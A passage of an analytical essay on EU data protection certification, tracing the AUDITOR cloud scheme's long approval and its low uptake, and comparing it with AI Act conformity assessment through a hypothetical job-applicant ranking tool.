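The doctors decide which patient data they collect and why, and the hosting company only follows their instructions. An examiner inspecting the company cannot tell whether a practice had a legal basis for recording something or should have deleted it years ago. Roßnagel and colleagues therefore wrote criteria that cover only the provider. As a rule of thumb, they treat the customer as responsible for the data it puts into the cloud, and the provider as responsible for the data it needs to run the service and charge for it.

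The customer must also choose a service in the right protection class. A medical practice that stores patient records with a host certified only for normal protection needs may be breaking the law, even if the host's certificate is valid.

If the company rents its servers from a subcontractor, its certificate covers only the operations for which the company itself is responsible. It also has to make sure that the subcontractor complies, and a certificate for the rented servers would help to show this.

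### Seven years to the first accreditation

The ministry initially funded AUDITOR for two years, until October 2019. The project ran from November 2017 to April 2024 instead, a total of 78 months. The delay arose mostly after the consortium had submitted the scheme:

| Stage | Period | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Check by DAkkS | February to November 2020 | 9 months |
| Examination by North Rhine-Westphalia's authority | November 2020 to January 2022 | 14 months |
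| Informal consultation with other European authorities | January 2022 to February 2024 | 25 months |
| Formal EDPB opinion | February to April 2024 | 2 months |
| Revision and approval of the criteria | April to June 2024 | 2 months |

Sunyaev and colleagues blame the novelty of the procedure. When the project began, nobody had set out how a German scheme would be approved, and AUDITOR and EuroPriSe were the first to seek approval. The rules also changed during the project. In 2020 the European Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, so the consortium had to rewrite its criteria on such transfers. In April 2021 the German authorities published new binding requirements for all schemes.

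The long European consultation was partly about private customers. The GDPR does not apply to people who process data for purely personal purposes, such as keeping family photos in the cloud. AUDITOR was meant to cover services for these customers too, but its criteria are written for customers who have duties under the GDPR. The authorities disagreed about what this meant for certification and referred the question to several committees. In its opinion, the EDPB held that the provider must fulfil its own duties as a processor even when the customer has none, and asked the consortium to specify which criteria apply in that case.

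North Rhine-Westphalia's authority approved the criteria on 28 June 2024, and DAkkS listed the scheme on 10 September, but no certification body was yet accredited for it. On 24 March 2025, more than seven years after the project had begun, eco's *Launch of AUDITOR* (2025) announced that DAkkS had accredited the first one, datenschutz cert, a member of the consortium.

### Approved schemes and the level of uptake

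The EDPB's public register, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, had 17 entries in August 2026 but only about ten different schemes for the whole EU, because the entries include the Greek and German accreditation requirements and list some schemes in several versions. Four of the schemes went through German authorities: AUDITOR, EuroPriSe, TÜV NORD's Trusted Site Data Privacy and a general scheme owned by datenschutz cert. According to the EDPB, EuroPriSe is now also a European seal, while AUDITOR remains a national scheme.

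The register shows how many schemes have been approved, but because it lists criteria and not the number of certificates issued, it cannot be used to tell whether firms want certificates.

That process is the first explanation for the low number. Sunyaev and colleagues report that other developers started schemes but, to their knowledge, never finished them, because approval took so much time and effort. Approval remains demanding for newcomers. PPC Land's *European board requires 26 changes to German data privacy certification* reports that the EDPB recommended 26 changes to TÜV NORD's criteria in July 2025.

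Firms also have to weigh the cost. If the hypothetical €50,000 examination from the first section is followed by two yearly checks at €10,000 each, a three-year certificate costs €70,000. At a 25% margin, a firm needs €280,000 in extra sales over those three years to recover it. Sunyaev and colleagues concede that it was initially unclear how much benefit certified firms would see in a data protection certificate compared with existing ones such as ISO/IEC 27001.

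The legal rewards do little to close this gap, partly because cloud providers can also get them by signing up to an approved code of conduct. Their industry draws up the rules in these codes, and the GDPR treats the codes much like certificates when it comes to evidence and fines. Sunyaev and colleagues expect codes to carry less weight as evidence than certificates because the industry has a greater stake in them. A provider may still prefer a code if the initial examination is less thorough.

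A certificate is more attractive when it permits something that would otherwise need a different legal basis. In April 2026 the EDPB approved a version of Europrivacy, a scheme from Luxembourg, for transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area, according to PPC Land's *Europrivacy gets EU seal of approval as a data transfer tool* (2026). An importer in one of these countries can use the certificate to help establish the safeguards that the GDPR requires for such transfers, which is not possible with an AUDITOR certificate.

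The GDPR also does not give certified services the preference in public purchasing that made Schleswig-Holstein's seal valuable. Sunyaev and colleagues hope that public tenders will require AUDITOR, as some already require the federal security catalogue for cloud services. But AUDITOR's criteria define the customer as a person or firm in the private sector, so a public office that required the certificate would be relying on an examination designed for other customers.

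The European Commission's 2025 reform proposals would not change these incentives, because they would not give certificate holders a guaranteed reduction in fines or an advantage in public tenders. In May, the Commission proposed that certification schemes take account of the needs of companies with fewer than 750 employees, not only those of small and medium-sized firms as they do now. Its wider package of November, the Digital Omnibus, would amend other parts of the GDPR, including the definition of personal data and the rules on reporting breaches.

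## Judging the conformity assessment of AI by the same four choices

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems instead of relying on voluntary certificates. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must show beforehand that it meets the law's requirements. Roßnagel asked for something similar in 2011, when he wanted manufacturers to test whether their products allow lawful processing.

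### What Roßnagel has said about AI

In the Hessischer Beauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit's *Dreiundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Siebter Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit* (2025), his authority's report for 2024, Roßnagel wrote that companies and public bodies in Hesse rely heavily on IT from large foreign firms, mainly American and Chinese, and that AI will deepen this reliance. In his view, most of these systems fall short of data protection requirements, so the organisations that use them cannot fulfil their own duties. He recommended switching to alternatives where possible and otherwise pressing the suppliers to adapt, as he was doing in talks with Microsoft.

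This extends his old complaint about manufacturers to AI but doesn't propose a way to assess AI systems. His authority's report for 2025, *Vierundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Achter Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit*, has an AI chapter on the German authorities' working group, language models that look up documents before answering, and the skills and legal rules that public offices need. None of its headings mentions certification or conformity assessment. The report also lists a December 2025 resolution by the conference of German data protection authorities, which called for the GDPR reform to make IT manufacturers responsible. Roßnagel belongs to that conference, but its members made the demand jointly.

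On this evidence, Roßnagel has said little about who should examine an AI system or against what standard. Any lessons for the AI Act are therefore inferred from his ideas on audits and seals rather than stated by him.

### Who assesses a high-risk system

An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may have a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit checks or biometrics. Or it may be a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product, if that law provides for outside assessment.

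For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system, and no outsider has to examine it before it goes on sale. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, calls this internal control. The provider checks its quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which manufacturers also put on toys and electrical goods.

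Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are subject to a stricter rule. Their provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a state, must examine the quality management and the technical documentation. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority carries out this examination instead.

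Harmonised standards are technical rules that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, a system that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A provider can comply without a standard, but then has to work out for itself what a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" means.

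Providers of AI in medical devices and similar products follow the procedure in the product law, which now includes the AI requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, clarified that AI inside a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product law lets manufacturers that follow harmonised standards assess their own products, they may still do so if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The amendment moved machinery out of this group and left it mostly to machinery law.

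The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance, and treats a new purpose the same way. For systems that keep learning after the sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its documentation at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

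### The dates and the missing standards

None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A design already on the market before the relevant date stays exempt until the provider changes it significantly, even if the provider keeps selling new copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they have not been significantly changed.

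Legislators cited the late standards as one reason for the delay. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's publication in the Official Journal on 19 October. The other standards were still in development that month.

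### How the AI Act differs from GDPR certification

| | GDPR certification | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the examiner looks at | Processing operations | The AI system and the provider's quality management |
| Standard | Compliance with the GDPR, spelled out in approved criteria | The Act's requirements, with harmonised standards where they exist |
| Examiner | Accredited certification body or supervisory authority | The provider for most Annex III uses, a notified body in other cases |
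| Reward | Seal, evidence of compliance, and a factor in fines | Permission to sell, shown by the CE mark |

The AI Act covers firms that Article 42 of the GDPR leaves out, such as the makers of software that hospitals run on their own servers. If the program contains high-risk AI, its maker has to assess it. But this assessment lacks the independent examiner that Roßnagel's audit and product certification both depended on. For example, a company that sells a recruitment tool assesses its own product.

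### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software firm develops a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and a retailer wants to run it on its own servers. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the uses in Annex III, so the tool is high-risk and the software firm assesses its conformity by internal control.

The firm has to identify the risks, such as the tool marking down people who took time off to raise children. It has to check its training and test data for bias, test the tool's accuracy and security, keep records, write instructions for employers, and design the tool so that a recruiter can overrule it. If the firm runs the tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications, and 300 of the men but only 240 of the women reach the shortlist, the women's success rate is 80% of the men's. The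 Act requires the firm to look for such a difference and take suitable measures, but contains no figure at which the difference becomes unacceptable. Until a standard gives more guidance, the firm sets the threshold and decides whether its own tool passes.

Some tests need sensitive data. For example, the firm may have to use health data to find out whether the tool disadvantages people with disabilities. The European Union's amendments allow this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The firm must restrict access to the data, share them with nobody else, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

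A GDPR certificate for the retailer would cover different questions. The retailer is the controller, so it would need a scheme open to controllers rather than AUDITOR, which is for cloud providers. The certification body would check whether the retailer has a legal basis for the data it collects, tells applicants about the tool, limits access to their files, and deletes the files of rejected applicants on time. It would also check whether a person or the tool makes the decision, because the GDPR restricts important decisions that are fully automated. It would not repeat the software firm's tests of how well the tool ranks people.

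Suppose 400 people apply and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. Both the software and the retailer's written procedure allow her to overrule the ranking, but nobody looks at the other 380. A certification body might notice this on a visit, but neither check monitors her daily work. The AI Act gives the retailer duties of its own, such as assigning competent people to oversee the tool, but the provider's conformity assessment does not test whether the retailer fulfils them. Neither check establishes whether the retailer was looking for the right qualities or whether it rejected a particular applicant unlawfully.

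### Why the CE mark wins few customers

Once the Act applies in full, every new applicant-ranking tool must carry the CE mark, so a retailer cannot use the mark to tell which of two tools is better. Schuler's association described this effect in the first half of its dilemma, where a compulsory certificate of compliance gives nobody an advantage.

The mark will be more informative at first, because older designs may stay on sale without it. A buyer in 2028 could tell a provider that has declared compliance from one that has not. But the exemption favours providers that do not improve their products. A firm that sells its first copy in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design avoids the assessment, while a competitor that redesigns its tool to reduce bias must undergo it. Roßnagel's audit, with its standard of continual improvement, would have favoured the competitor.

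The CE mark does not need to attract customers to enforce the legal minimum, since the Act bars anyone from selling a new design without it. But it gives providers little reason to exceed that minimum, and Roßnagel's rewards could help with this. For example, a public employer could prefer tools whose providers publish the results of independent bias tests. Edelman's findings on website seals would apply to these tests too, so the preference would make sense only if careless providers could not pass them.

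### Waiting for standards and examiners

AUDITOR took more than seven years from the start of the project to its first accredited certification body. The first harmonised AI standard took about three years and five months from the Commission's request, and it covers only quality management. Meyer-Vitali wrote in *AI Act / KI-VO und Standardisierung* (2025) that many aspects still had to be defined before anyone could examine AI systems carefully.

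Delay does more harm in a compulsory system. While approval of AUDITOR was pending, cloud providers went without a certificate but still had to obey the GDPR. When the AI standards were late, legislators postponed the legal duties too, so applicants will wait 16 months longer for protection from a badly tested ranking tool.

The comparison has limits, because the applicant-ranking tool needs no notified body and its provider may legally assess it without a harmonised standard. Self-assessment avoids the wait for examiners that delayed GDPR certification. Providers throughout the EU can use a harmonised standard as soon as it is published, whereas AUDITOR had to wait for other countries' authorities and remains a national scheme.

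Providers of biometric systems are more exposed because the quality management standard does not cover the technical requirements for the system itself, so as things stand they would have to use a notified body. For products, the European Union has let existing notified bodies assess AI under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Authorities would then have about six months to process the last applications before the product duties begin. That looks short, since AUDITOR's first certification body was accredited almost nine months after the criteria were approved, although the two procedures differ.

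Bull's question about the guidelines committee in the 2009 audit bill, namely who writes the standards, also applies to AI. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced a request that raises a related concern about openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Consulting fewer people to speed up the work would make that concern harder to answer.

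### When the system changes after the check

An AI provider may replace the language model inside its tool several times during the three-year life of a GDPR certificate, and each replacement can change who reaches the shortlist. The AI Act therefore requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, whenever it happens. Under internal control, however, the provider is the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

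The exception for learning systems shows that this depends on continued measurement. Suppose the software firm retrains its tool every month on recruiters' decisions, and its documentation allows this as long as women's success rate stays at or above 75% of men's. If the rate starts at 80% and falls by one percentage point a month, it drops below the limit in the sixth month, and the firm will know only if it is still measuring. The Act requires providers to monitor their systems after the sale, so it deals with change better than a seal that records one successful test.

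Examining the firm's management would be useful here, because a firm with a reliable way of finding faults can catch those that appear after the examiner has left. That was the idea behind Roßnagel's audit, and the Act's quality management requirement comes close to it. But an applicant cannot learn how biased the tool is today from the fact that the firm is well managed, so examining management cannot replace testing the system.

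### Is data protection the right comparison?

One objection to all these lessons is that the AI Act is product safety law. It uses CE marks, harmonised standards and notified bodies, as EU medical device law does. GDPR certification, by contrast, is voluntary and assesses how an organisation processes data. On this view, medical device regulation is a better guide to the AI Act than a cloud certificate that few firms have had the chance to obtain.

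The legal basis mostly supports the objection. The European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the German text of the Act, cites the treaty articles on data protection and the internal market, but only a few of its rules, mainly on biometrics and policing, are based on the data protection article. The 2026 amendments specifically name only the internal market article.

The objection is convincing for AI in a medical device, because the existing notified bodies know the products and the main danger is physical injury. The objection is weaker for the applicant-ranking tool, where the danger is unfair treatment. An engineer can measure whether a toaster's voltage is dangerous, but there is no agreed unit for measuring how fair a ranking is, and much depends on how the employer uses the tool. Data protection examiners have long had to deal with both difficulties.

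The Act allows a change of examiner if self-assessment fails. According to the European Commission's edition of Article 43, the Commission may extend notified-body checks to recruitment tools and the other uses in Annex III. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.
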